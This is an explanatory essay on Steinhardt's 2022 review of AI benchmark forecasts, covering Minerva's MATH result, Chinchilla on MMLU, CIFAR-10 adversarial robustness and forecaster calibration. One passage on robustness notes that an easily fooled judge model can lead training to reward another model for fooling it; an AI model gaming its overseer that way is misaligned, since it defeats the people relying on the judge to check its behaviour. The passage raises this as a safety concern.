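# Steinhardt's "AI Forecasting: One Year In" (2022) and the Minerva result on MATH

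## What did forecasters predict in 2021, and what were the results a year later?

In July 2022, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published "AI Forecasting: One Year In", a blog post comparing AI systems' test scores with forecasts his research group had commissioned a year earlier. The forecasts were furthest off on MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters' combined median for the best score on 30 June 2022 was 12.7%, meaning they thought the result was as likely to be above that as below it. The best score on that date was 50.3%, achieved by Minerva, a Google language model trained further on technical text. Google released the result that same day.

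Scores on a broad test of academic and professional knowledge were also well above the forecasts, and scores on a video test were slightly above them. Progress fell short of the forecasts only on the fourth test, which measures how well image classifiers handle images deliberately altered to fool them.

### Steinhardt and the contest

Steinhardt is an assistant professor of statistics who previously worked for OpenAI and the foundation Open Philanthropy, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. The Future of Life Institute's *Jacob Noah Steinhardt* gives his reasons for working on the dangers of AI. He expects AI to transform society within decades, perhaps by automating and then surpassing almost all human labour, and he is interested in forecasts because he considers "better forecasting of AI capabilities" one of the requirements for a good outcome.

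Open Philanthropy paid for the forecasts by directly funding Hypermind, a forecasting platform whose users earn prizes for accurate predictions. The funding was probably the $147,180 contract "to support forecasts on AI development" that Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind* page lists for March 2021. The contest opened in August 2021 and accepted entries until the end of September.

Entrants forecast the best published score on four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two further questions covered how much computing power different countries and organisations would use. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool spread over the four years, with more of the money on the later dates. Steinhardt put the number of participants at 60 to 70, but Eli Lifland, a forecaster who entered, reports finishing 70th out of 146 in the first year's round (*Personal forecasting retrospective 2020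 2022*, 2022). The larger number may include people who answered only some of the questions.

Each forecaster submitted a probability distribution over possible MATH scores for 2022, which showed both their best guess and how uncertain they were about it. Hypermind combined these distributions into a crowd forecast. One participant, commenting under Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), recalled that the platform also plotted the current score on each benchmark, and suspected that this pulled less informed forecasters towards low numbers.

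Platforms of this kind typically pay by a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which forecasters expect to earn most by reporting what they really believe. A simple version works on yes-or-no events. Suppose a forecaster states a probability *p* that the best MATH score will stay below 20%. The platform pays $100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)²) if it does stay below, and $100 × (1 − *p*²) if it does not. Now take someone who privately thinks the chance is 70%:

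| Stated probability | Payment if the score stays below 20% | Payment if it does not | Expected payment at a true belief of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $91.00 | $51.00 | $79.00 |
| 95% | $99.75 | $9.75 | $72.75 |
| 100% | $100.00 | $0 | $70.00 |

Exaggerating from 70% to 95% earns the forecaster $8.75 more if the event happens and $41.25 less if it doesn't. In general, a forecaster who believes *q* and states *p* gives up $100 × (*p* − *q*)² in expectation, which is zero only when the two are equal. A distribution over test scores gives a probability for every threshold (below 10%, below 11%, and so on), and a scoring rule can apply the same penalty at each one. An entrant who put nearly all the probability in a narrow band around 13% would therefore earn a little extra if the score fell in that band, but would lose heavily at every threshold between 13% and 50% if the score was about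 50%, as it turned out to be.

### The four benchmarks

Steinhardt helped create two of the tests. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), which he co-authored, introduced 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. In one of the easier problems, Tom has a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the solver must count the different pairs he could pick. There are six pairs of different colours and one pair of yellows, so the answer is 7. In a harder one, the solver must find the product of the real parts of the two solutions to *x*² + 2*x* = *i*, where *i* is the square root of −1. The answer is (1 − √2)/2. A program checks only the final answer, not the working, and guessing is of little use because the answers are free-form.

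People also find the problems hard. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of them to each of six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8 (40%), and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 (90%). The sample was small, so these scores are rough, but they were the only human scores available to compare with a machine's.

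The best model on MATH in 2021 was GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which scored 6.9% after extra training on mathematics. GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger, scored 5.2% when given only a few worked examples. Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated from such results that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. Accuracy rose from 5.4% for the smallest GPT-2, with 0.1 billion parameters, to 6.9% for the largest, or about 1.3 points for every tenfold increase in size. At that rate, gaining the remaining 33 points would take about 26 more tenfold increases. They concluded that making existing models bigger would not be enough and that the field needed new algorithms. A forecaster who read the paper in August 2021 had good reason to expect slow progress.

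The second benchmark, MMLU, comes from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which Steinhardt also co-authored. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected them from practice exams and other free online sources. In one high-school question, the test-taker must work out how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, and so on up to 100 (76). In a professional medicine question, a man has low blood calcium after surgery for thyroid cancer, and the test-taker must work out which artery the surgeon damaged. Random guessing yields 25%. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at 89.8%, partly from real exam-takers' results and partly from educated guesses. The best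 model in their paper, a question-answering system named UnifiedQA, scored 48.9%.

Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise an action in a short video. *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense* (Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues, 2017) describes the first version, which had 108,499 clips of two to six seconds; the contest used its larger successor. Crowd workers received a template such as "Dropping something into something", chose the objects and filmed the action. The system has to pick the right template out of 174, whatever the objects are. The templates leave the objects open in order to make systems learn about motion and physical contact. In one clip, a person moves a hole puncher closer to a pair of scissors, and a single frame does not show whether the two are coming together or moving apart.

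The last benchmark uses CIFAR-10, an old and widely used set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Classifying the unaltered pictures was already fairly easy in 2021, so forecasters predicted robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a system still classifies correctly after an attacker has made small changes chosen to cause errors. In a typical case, the attacker slightly shifts the colour values of many pixels in a photograph of a truck. A person still sees a truck, but an ordinary classifier may label it a ship.

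### What the crowd expected, and how it struck Steinhardt

The forecasters' median predictions for MATH were 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. They expected progress to speed up, with yearly gains of roughly 6, 8, 10 and 21 points from a starting score of 6.9%. They also expected a machine to score higher within four years than the student who disliked mathematics.

Steinhardt thought the forecasters were predicting remarkably fast progress on MATH. In "Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting", an August 2021 blog post, he wrote that he had expected MATH to stay hard for machines in the near future. He would be "pretty impressed" by a system that solved more than half the problems and "super-impressed" by one that solved 80%. The forecasters predicted 50% accuracy in 2025, and he read their trend as pointing to 80% by about 2028. "This still just seems wild to me",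 he commented. He had not written down his own distribution beforehand, but he doubted that even the top end of his range for 2025 would have included 50%.

Steinhardt nonetheless assumed that the forecasters were right, despite his own intuition. He said he was curious how they had arrived at their numbers and that he now expected more AI progress over the next four years. The MMLU forecasts also raised his expectations. Lifland thought Steinhardt deferred to the forecasters too readily, since anyone could enter the contest, and predicted slower progress than the crowd on every question about the speed of progress. So in the autumn of 2021, the disagreement was over whether the crowd had predicted too much progress.

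### The results of June 2022

| Benchmark | Crowd median for 30 June 2022 | Best score on that date | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The crowd's forecasts for MATH and MMLU look worse when the starting points are taken into account. Accuracy on MATH started at 6.9%, and forecasters expected it to rise about 6 points in the first year, but it rose 43. On MMLU, they expected a gain of about 8 points over the original paper's 48.9%, and the actual gain was nearly 19. Both results fell outside the range to which the crowd had assigned 90% probability. The misses on video and robust accuracy were small by comparison, and the crowd had given some probability to results like these.

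The 2022 result for MATH depended on Google publishing Minerva on 30 June. According to Steinhardt, Minerva raised the best score from 7% to 50% in a single step. Had Google published a day later, the official result would have been about 7%, and the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too optimistic. Steinhardt heard that Google's choice of date was a coincidence.

That is a reason to be wary of using the 37.6-point gap to measure the forecasters' error on one question, but it is a weaker defense of their forecasts for later years. Whichever side of the deadline Minerva fell on, it scored more than twice the crowd's median for 2023 and well above the median for 2024. With three years still to go, it was 1.7 points short of the 52% forecast for 2025, which Steinhardt had found so hard to believe. Barnett (2021) asked on the public forecasting site Metaculus *What will be the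 best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* by 2025, and the question resolved at 94.8%.

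## Why did scores on MATH and MMLU jump while adversarial robustness lagged?

Minerva achieved its MATH score by combining further training on technical text, step-by-step solutions, and a vote over many attempts at each problem. The MMLU record rose mainly because DeepMind trained language models on more and probably better text. None of these methods makes an image classifier harder to fool, and the adversarial robustness record did not change during the forecast year.

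### How Minerva reached 50.3%

Google made Minerva by taking PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters trained on general text, and training it further on a new collection of 38.5 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*). A little under half of the tokens came from web pages containing mathematics, and the rest came from papers on the preprint server arXiv. Software that cleans web pages for training often removes formulas, so the Google team chose pages that display formulas with a tool called MathJax and kept the notation intact.

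To test Minerva on a problem, the team gave it four other MATH problems with full solutions, followed by the new one. Following these examples, Minerva wrote a chain of thought (the intermediate steps) and then a final answer, without a calculator. One problem asks where the line parallel to *y* = 4*x* + 6 through the point (5, 10) crosses the *y*-axis. A 62-billion-parameter version of Minerva took the slope of 4 from the given line, wrote *y* − 10 = 4(*x* − 5), simplified this to *y* = 4*x* − 10 and correctly answered −10.

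The last step was majority voting. The largest model wrote 64 solutions to each problem, with some randomness in the choice of words, and the team submitted the most common final answer. This can succeed even when most of the solutions are wrong, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another while right ones agree. Take the MATH problem about pairs of Tom's six marbles, and suppose the 64 solutions came out like this:

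| Final answer | How a solution might reach it | Solutions out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Correct: six pairs of different colours and one yellow pair | 24 |
| 6 | Leaves out the yellow pair | 16 |
| 15 | Treats all six marbles as different | 11 |
| Other numbers | Assorted slips | 13 |

Forty of the 64 solutions are wrong, so one picked at random has a 37.5% chance of being right, but the vote still returns 7. Voting fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. If 30 solutions had left out the yellow pair, the vote would have returned 6. Failures like this were common in practice. When the 62-billion-parameter model wrote 256 solutions per problem, at least one had the right final answer on 84.5% of problems, but the vote picked it on only 43.4%.

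Lewkowycz and colleagues tested three sizes of model on MATH:

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one solution | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

For the largest model, the further training added 24.8 points (about 60% of the total gain) and voting added 16.7 (about 40%). This split doesn't isolate the effect of chain of thought, because the four worked examples prompt PaLM to write out its steps too.

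Increasing model size alone improved MATH scores much less than Minerva's methods did. Extending the GPT-2 trend from Hendrycks and colleagues' 2021 paper to 540 billion parameters gives about 10%, close to PaLM's 8.8%. The comparison is loose, since GPT-2 had extra training on mathematics and PaLM did not. But the smallest Minerva, with a single solution per problem, beat a PaLM more than sixty times its size. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that bigger models would not be enough. They had called for new algorithms, but the gains came mostly from better training data, plus a simple way of using more computation on each problem.

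Some of the jump also reflects a lack of earlier testing. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest public model, on MATH and got a score of 19.1%, above the crowd's median forecast of 12.7%. The best previously published score was GPT-2's 6.9%, so by mid-2022 the published results understated what existing models could do.

### Checks for faulty reasoning and memorisation

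A model may reach a correct final answer through bad reasoning or by reproducing a solution from its training text. Lewkowycz and colleagues checked for both, using the 62-billion-parameter model rather than the one that set the record.

The Minerva researchers read the model's solutions to 100 problems, 20 at each of MATH's five difficulty levels, to check its reasoning. About 8% of the correct answers came with incomplete or wrong reasoning, rising to 30% at the hardest level. The 30% is a rough estimate because it represents at most six solutions. Removing 8% of the correct answers would lower the model's single-solution score from 27.6% to about 25%. The forecasts covered only final answers, so these flaws do not affect the comparison with them.

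To look for memorised problems, the team took the 100 correctly answered problems with the most lopsided model votes, expecting memorised answers to produce near-unanimous votes. They searched the mathematical web pages in the training data for similar wording and read the 250 closest matches. None contained any of the 100 problems, although some MATH problems do appear elsewhere on the web. The search did not cover the arXiv papers or PaLM's original training text, and it could have missed paraphrased problems.

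The team also changed the wording or numbers in 20 problems that the model had solved. If the model had memorised the answers, its accuracy should have fallen on the new versions, but there was no clear drop. Twenty problems are too few to reveal a small effect. A model that had memorised the method for a particular problem could also pass this test by applying that method to the new numbers.

Finally, they compared the model's correct solutions with the official ones. Only 160 of the 5,000 test problems had a model solution that closely resembled the official one. Even if the model had copied all of these, discounting them would lower its voting score of 43.4% by at most 3.2 points.

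These checks make it very unlikely that memorisation explains the jump. The 62-billion-parameter model scored about 30 points above the crowd's median forecast of 12.7%, so about 70% of its correct answers would have to be spurious to close the gap. Memorisation may still have raised scores modestly, particularly for the 540-billion-parameter model, since larger models tend to memorise more.

### More text, smaller model: the MMLU record

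GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9% on MMLU. In December 2021, just over two months after the contest closed to entries, DeepMind published Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that Gopher scored 60.0%, already above the crowd's median forecast of 57.1% for June 2022.

Gopher's size was probably only part of the reason. *LLaMA* (2023), a paper on a later family of language models, suggests that Gopher may owe its lead over GPT-3 on MMLU to the large number of books in its training text, since the two perform about equally on other tests. The largest Gopher model beat the smaller ones on 55 of MMLU's 57 subjects. The exceptions were abstract algebra and high-school mathematics, which fits PaLM's poor score on MATH.

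DeepMind's next model, Chinchilla, raised the record to 67.5% in March 2022 with a quarter of Gopher's parameters. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, had asked how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training text. The computation needed for training is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, so halving the size of the model pays for twice as much text. They trained more than 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text. One of their three methods fitted the results to a formula for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

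*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of text grows. If developers use all their extra computation to make the model larger, the third term doesn't shrink. All three methods indicated that developers should increase model size and the amount of text at about the same rate. With ten times the computation, each should be about 3.2 times as large. The usual advice, from a 2020 study, was to make the model 5.5 times as large and the amount of text only 1.8 times as large.

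By the new rule, Gopher was far too big for the amount of text it had trained on:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 67.5% |

Chinchilla used about as much computation as Gopher and did better on 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects. It did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic, so more general text was no substitute for the mathematical training that Minerva received. Chinchilla's ratio of twenty training tokens per parameter is also not best for every model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now often use far more, because a smaller model is cheaper to run once many people are using it.

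Chinchilla's improvement over Gopher accounted for most of the crowd's error on MMLU. Gopher scored 2.9 points above the median forecast, and Chinchilla added another 7.5. Hoffmann and colleagues printed the Hypermind forecasts beside their results and pointed out that Chinchilla had already passed the 63.4% expected for June 2023.

Leaked questions may also have raised MMLU scores, because the questions come from existing exams. *Atlas* (2022), which presents a model that looks up passages before answering, estimates that 2.8% of the questions appeared in the model's collection of web text. Removing the suspect passages lowered its score from 56.4% to 55.8%. Chinchilla's training text was about 35 times larger and may have contained more of the questions, but leakage would need to have had a much bigger effect to explain a 10.4-point gap.

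Chinchilla may not have been the best model on MMLU at the deadline. Google had announced PaLM in April 2022, and both *LLaMA* and *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) give its score as 69.3%. But the contest counted only published scores, and the evidence suggests that this one was published after June. Lewkowycz and colleagues, who worked at Google, still listed Chinchilla as the published record holder on MMLU's science and mathematics subjects, even though PaLM did better in their own tests. *Atlas* (August 2022) also lists Chinchilla as the best model in its comparison and doesn't include PaLM. Neither point is conclusive. If Steinhardt did miss an eligible score, the crowd's error was 12.2 points rather than 10.4.

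### Why the robustness record stood still

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard CIFAR-10 robustness test. The attacker knows everything about the classifier and may move every colour value in an image up or down by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The test runs four automated attacks in sequence and counts an image as correct only if the classifier withstands all of them. A better attack might still succeed, so the result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. In the *RobustBench* list of models, an ordinary classifier that gets 94.8% of unaltered images right scores 0% under attack.

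The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the classifier throughout its training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the objective as a minimum over a maximum:

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *δ* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ], with every entry of *δ* between −8/255 and 8/255

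Here *x* is a training image with colour values rescaled to between 0 and 1, *y* is its correct label, and *f* is the classifier with parameters *θ*. The attacker adds the change *δ*, and the loss *L* is high when the classifier does badly. The inner part is a search for the most damaging change within the limits, and the outer part adjusts the parameters so that the classifier does well even on the altered images.

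The attack takes ten steps. Each one shifts every colour value by 2 (on the 0 to 255 scale) in whichever direction raises the loss, then caps the total change at 8. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the resulting images, then repeats the process with new ones. The attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as usual.

The contest's official result of 66.6% was an old score. The top model on the leaderboard in Croce and colleagues' paper dates from March 2021, five months before the contest opened, and has a robust accuracy of 66.56%. In their later list, every model with a higher score dates from 2023 or after. Steinhardt described progress as "somewhat slower than expected", but the top score on this measure had not risen at all by June 2022, when the crowd had expected it to be about 4 points higher.

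The record began to rise again in 2023, when two models reached 70.7% and 71.1%, passing the crowd's forecast for June 2022. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% in 2024, the highest score in the list and a gain of about 7 points in a little over three years.

Their study also gives reason to doubt that more computation could produce a jump like the one on MATH. They trained classifiers of various sizes on various amounts of artificially generated images and fitted a formula similar to Hoffmann and colleagues'. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end AI chips. Their record model used a little over 10²¹, about a billionth as many.

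People score only about 90% on this test. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that had fooled their best model. They estimated that the original label no longer fits roughly one altered image in ten. A classifier that saw these images exactly as people do would therefore lose about 10 points.

### Was the robustness result a warning about safety?

Steinhardt called the result "somewhat worrying" because it suggested that AI capabilities were advancing quickly and safety properties slowly. There is a good case for counting adversarial robustness as a safety property. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the non-profit FAR.AI, argues that all current machine-learning systems are vulnerable to attack and that this is a serious problem for existing alignment proposals. Many of these proposals use one model to judge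 another's behaviour. If the judge is easy to fool, training can reward the second model for fooling it rather than for behaving well.

The FAR.AI article adds that people working on safety have often assumed the problem would go away on its own. The CIFAR-10 results are evidence against that. Classifiers have long classified almost all ordinary images correctly, but the best one still fails on about a quarter of attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues' projections suggest that scale will not close the gap at any affordable cost.

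The forecast result on its own is much weaker evidence. It concerns a single test, and 66.6% was within the crowd's 90% interval. A perfectly calibrated median forecast is too high half the time. Records also tend to move in jumps, so one year without a new one is little evidence about the underlying pace. The MATH record, for example, had not moved for more than a year before Minerva.

How much the test reflects safety in practice is also debatable. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the attacks are unrealistically strong, since even simple software can detect nearly all the altered images, and that results on such tiny images do not carry over to larger ones. The first objection is weaker if the attacker knows about the detector and can try to fool it too. But Croce and colleagues themselves say that resistance to small changes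 is necessary for robustness, not sufficient.

Steinhardt's comparison therefore holds up for adversarial robustness, though the record's slow rise since 2021 supports it better than the one-year result did. His broader claim about safety properties would need evidence on other properties, such as whether language models tell the truth or follow instructions, and the contest had no questions about those.

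## Were the forecasters poor, or was the progress surprising?

Steinhardt concluded that the progress really was surprising, and most of the evidence supports him. Forecasters with better records and better pay expected even slower progress on MATH than the Hypermind crowd did. But the crowd also made an avoidable mistake by treating a large jump on a new, barely attempted benchmark as close to impossible, even though scores on language benchmarks had jumped that much before.

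### How unlikely were two misses out of four?

A calibrated forecaster's 90% credible intervals contain the result nine times out of ten. Two of the crowd's four intervals, those for MATH and MMLU, did not. If the forecasters were calibrated and the four questions were independent, the chances were:

- no misses: 0.9⁴ = 65.6%
- one miss: 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 29.2%
- two or more misses: 100% − 65.6% − 29.2% = 5.2%

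A calibrated crowd would therefore do this badly about once in 19 contests.

That is a little unfair to the forecasters, because the questions were not independent. Language models set the records on both MATH and MMLU, so a general improvement in language models would raise both scores. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that Minerva, which did well on MATH, also scored 75.0% on MMLU's science and mathematics subjects, against 54.9% for Chinchilla. In the extreme case, the crowd would always miss both of these benchmarks or neither. The chance of at least two misses would then be the 10% chance of missing the pair, plus a 0.9% chance (0.9 × 0.1²) of getting the pair right and missing both of the others. The chance is therefore between 5% and 11%, which is only modest evidence of poor calibration.

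The size of the MATH miss is stronger evidence. In "Language models surprised us", a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Open Philanthropy grantmaker Ajeya Cotra noted that the crowd had thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. If the crowd's forecast was a bell curve centred on 12.7%, with a 5% chance of a score above 20%, its standard deviation (a measure of the curve's width) would be 4.4 points. The actual score of 50.3% would then be 8.5 standard deviations above the centre, which is practically impossible under such a forecast, whether or not the questions are independent.

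### Were the forecasters badly paid, constrained or unskilled?

In *AI Forecasting: One Year In*, Steinhardt considered three reasons the forecasters might have done poorly. The pay was low, Hypermind's website limited how much uncertainty a forecast could express, and the forecasters may have lacked the right skills, since such forecasters mostly work on geopolitics.

The pay was even lower than he suggested. He divided each benchmark's $5,000 by 60 to 70 participants and four years, which gives about $20 per question. But only $3,000 of the contest's $30,000 was for 2022, or about $500 for each of the six questions if Hypermind divided it evenly. That is roughly $8 per participant, or less than $4 if there were 146 participants. Accurate forecasters could expect more than the average, but hardly enough to pay for a day's research. Lifland also complained in 2021 that a fixed prize pool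 discouraged entrants from sharing their reasoning, because helping a rival meant earning less.

Steinhardt's best reply to all three excuses is a separate forecast that he commissioned from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters he chose for their track record and their interest in AI. He paid them about $2,500, roughly five times the prize money for the whole crowd on MATH in 2022. They used a tool called Elicit, which allowed a distribution of any shape. According to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*, its members include a doctoral student in machine learning who forecasts mainly on AI. Another member, Misha Yagudin, has a Brier score of 0.185 on one forecasting site, where the median is 0.275. (A Brier score is the average squared error of a forecaster's probabilities, so lower is better.)

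Samotsvety gave the best MATH score only about a one-in-four chance of exceeding 50.3% by 2026, whereas the Hypermind crowd's median forecast for 2025 was 52%. Samotsvety's forecasters had better pay, more flexible tools and more relevant skill than the crowd, yet they were more pessimistic. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the crowd went wrong because it lacked those advantages.

Steinhardt inferred that 50.3% would have been much further into the tail of any forecast Samotsvety made for 2022. He must be right about the direction, because a record can only rise, so the chance of passing 50.3% by 2022 cannot exceed the chance of passing it by 2026. How much further is less clear. If Samotsvety's 25% chance of passing it by 2026 is spread evenly over five years, the first year gets 5%, and Minerva's score is at the edge of a 90% interval instead of far outside it. Samotsvety may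 have had a worse best guess than the crowd but a better sense of its own uncertainty.

Steinhardt's other example was Lifland, whom he called a superforecaster, meaning a generalist with a strong measured track record. Lifland is also a member of Samotsvety, so the two examples overlap. Steinhardt's post included a chart presented as Lifland's MATH forecast for 2022. The true result was even further out on this chart than on the crowd's. Lifland pointed out in the comments that the chart was for a different question. He posted the right one, said it was "not really more flattering" and called his prediction quite poor.

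He also explained how much Hypermind had limited his forecasts. On MATH, his forecast was narrower than the maximum width the site allowed. He would have given high scores more weight if Hypermind had let him combine several curves, as Metaculus does, but he was 90% sure that the actual result of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. On MMLU, the limit did constrain him, and his notes from the time include "Why is the max SD so low???" (SD is the standard deviation). He thought there was a 40% chance that his forecast would have included the actual MMLU result if he could have made it wider, and that the same might be true of the crowd.

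In 2021, the year before the Minerva result, Lifland complained about the limits, and that August Steinhardt warned that the crowd's range for MATH in 2025, roughly 40% to 60%, might be artificially narrow.

A single bell curve is a bad fit for a question like MATH. A curve centred on 12.7% with 50.3% at its 95th percentile would need a standard deviation of 23 points, which would put 29% of its probability on scores below zero. A forecaster could avoid this by putting 90% of the probability on a narrow curve around 12.7% and spreading the other 10% evenly over scores from 10% to 90%, to allow for a breakthrough. The chance of a score above 50.3% would then be about 5%, while the median would rise by only about half a point. Hypermind's entrants could not submit this forecast, although Lifland says he would not have gone that far even if he could.

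### What if Google had waited a day?

Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) announced Minerva on Google's research blog on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted for the forecasts. If Google had waited a day, the crowd would have missed on only one of the four forecasts, assuming that GPT-2's old record was inside its interval. A calibrated crowd misses on at least one of four 34% of the time, so Steinhardt would have had much less to explain.

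The accident of timing weakens the evidence that the crowd misjudged what would be published by that date. It does much less to defend the crowd's view of what AI could do, because Minerva already existed on 29 June and even the public davinci-002 could beat the crowd's median forecast.

The accident also shows that a better forecast would have split most of its probability between the two likely outcomes for the first year. Either nobody would publish a serious attempt at MATH and the record would stay near 7%, or somebody would and the record might rise a long way. The crowd's median was between these two outcomes.

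In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, a post from July 2022, Steinhardt made his own forecast for the following year and allowed for no significant progress on MATH. He counted six papers since the start of 2019 whose language models had set records across many tests, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers appear at random at that rate, the chance of a year with none is *e*^(−1.7), or 18%. For papers aimed specifically at mathematics, he guessed a rate of 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of none. If the two kinds of paper were independent, the chance of a year with neither would be 6%. But a quiet year for one kind is probably a quiet year for the other, and the makers of a new language model might not test it on MATH. He settled on a 12% chance of no significant progress.

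None of this affects the MMLU result. DeepMind had published Chinchilla's score three months before the deadline, so an earlier deadline within those three months would have given the same result. The limit on width may explain part of the MMLU miss, and the date explains much of the MATH miss, but neither explains both misses.

### Could the forecasters have seen it coming?

Lifland later said he had underestimated how many easy improvements remained and how quickly researchers would find them once GPT-3 had drawn so many people to language models. He had also paid too little attention to how fast scores usually rise on new language benchmarks. His example was SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks on which models overtook humans about a year and a half after its release.

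In the paper that introduced MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that extra training on mathematics exercises let a model with 0.1 billion parameters match one 130 times larger that had not received it. They could not give GPT-3 the same training because OpenAI did not allow it. A forecaster could have concluded that the obvious next step, training a large model on plenty of mathematics, was an easy improvement that no one had yet tried.

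Other results in the same paper suggested the opposite. The models' accuracy fell when they wrote out their steps before answering. A forecaster who trusted the paper would therefore have had little reason to expect much from this technique, which Minerva later relied on.

Owain Evans, an AI researcher, argued in a comment on Steinhardt's post that the forecast should have been wider. Researchers had tried very few models and methods on MATH by 2021, so the low scores were weak evidence of what a determined effort could achieve. Progress in mathematics may also come in jumps, because a model that becomes reliable at two-digit arithmetic or elementary algebra can suddenly solve many more problems. Evans compared MATH to LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. The best score on LAMBADA rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost the same jump as on MATH. He thought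 forecasters should have given even a score of 80% on MATH more than a 5% chance, though he admitted he was speaking with hindsight.

People remembered LAMBADA and SuperGLUE because progress on them was fast. Lifland said he had not seen a thorough analysis, and benchmarks with slower progress would bring the average down. Steinhardt's research group looked at a published chart of progress on several datasets and found that huge early gains, followed by slower ones, were common. But Evans's argument doesn't depend on such gains being the norm. If one new language benchmark in ten behaved like LAMBADA, a forecast that all but ruled out 50% was too narrow.

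MATH may also have been easier than its reputation suggested. One person had publicly bet against rapid AI progress, and a high score on MATH was one of the conditions for losing. He had relied on descriptions of the dataset as competition-level mathematics. When he read the problems after Minerva's release, he found that many needed only routine calculation, some of it simple enough for Wolfram Alpha. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning the bet by 2026 to about 50%, but said he had learned more about MATH than about language models. Another commenter replied that if the problems had been within reach all along, existing models were more capable than people had believed, which was a reason to expect faster progress.

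The reply is good, and the claim that MATH was easy is overstated, because the student who disliked mathematics got only 40% of his sample right.

Lifland brought forward his own median date for an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033. Even 2033 was too late, since AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, as *Hurtling through 2026* notes.

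### Did the crowd do better than the researchers?

Steinhardt wrote that the crowd's forecasts had been better than his own, and probably better than the median machine-learning researcher's.

Steinhardt's statements from August 2021 support the first claim. He had found the crowd's forecasts for MATH surprisingly high, and they turned out to be too low. But his doubts were mainly about 2025, and he never gave a number for 2022. The crowd's advantage over him in the first year was probably small compared with the size of its error. If he had predicted 8%, he would have been 42.3 points too low, against 37.6 for the crowd. If Google had released Minerva a day later, 8% would have been the better forecast.

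The second claim has weaker support. Steinhardt believed he expected somewhat faster progress than most researchers did, and some of his students thought he expected much faster progress. If so, the median researcher would have predicted even less progress than he did, and therefore less than the crowd. He also recalled that when his group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do. Steinhardt had worried about this himself.

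The argument depends on Steinhardt's impression of what other researchers thought, which he formed from the people he happened to know and wrote down after seeing the results. Nobody could check this impression, because hardly any researchers had registered forecasts. Cotra looked for advance predictions like Steinhardt's from other people and found none. A year later, in *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt still called the evidence that experts had underestimated progress anecdotal, though by then he had seen registered forecasts that reflected better on researchers.

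The MATH paper is the closest thing to a written record from 2021. In it, Hendrycks and colleagues warned that bigger models would not be enough and wrote that even 40% accuracy would be impressive. This fits Steinhardt's account, but he co-authored the paper, so it is hardly independent evidence. The warning was also only about model size and gave no date by which better methods might arrive.

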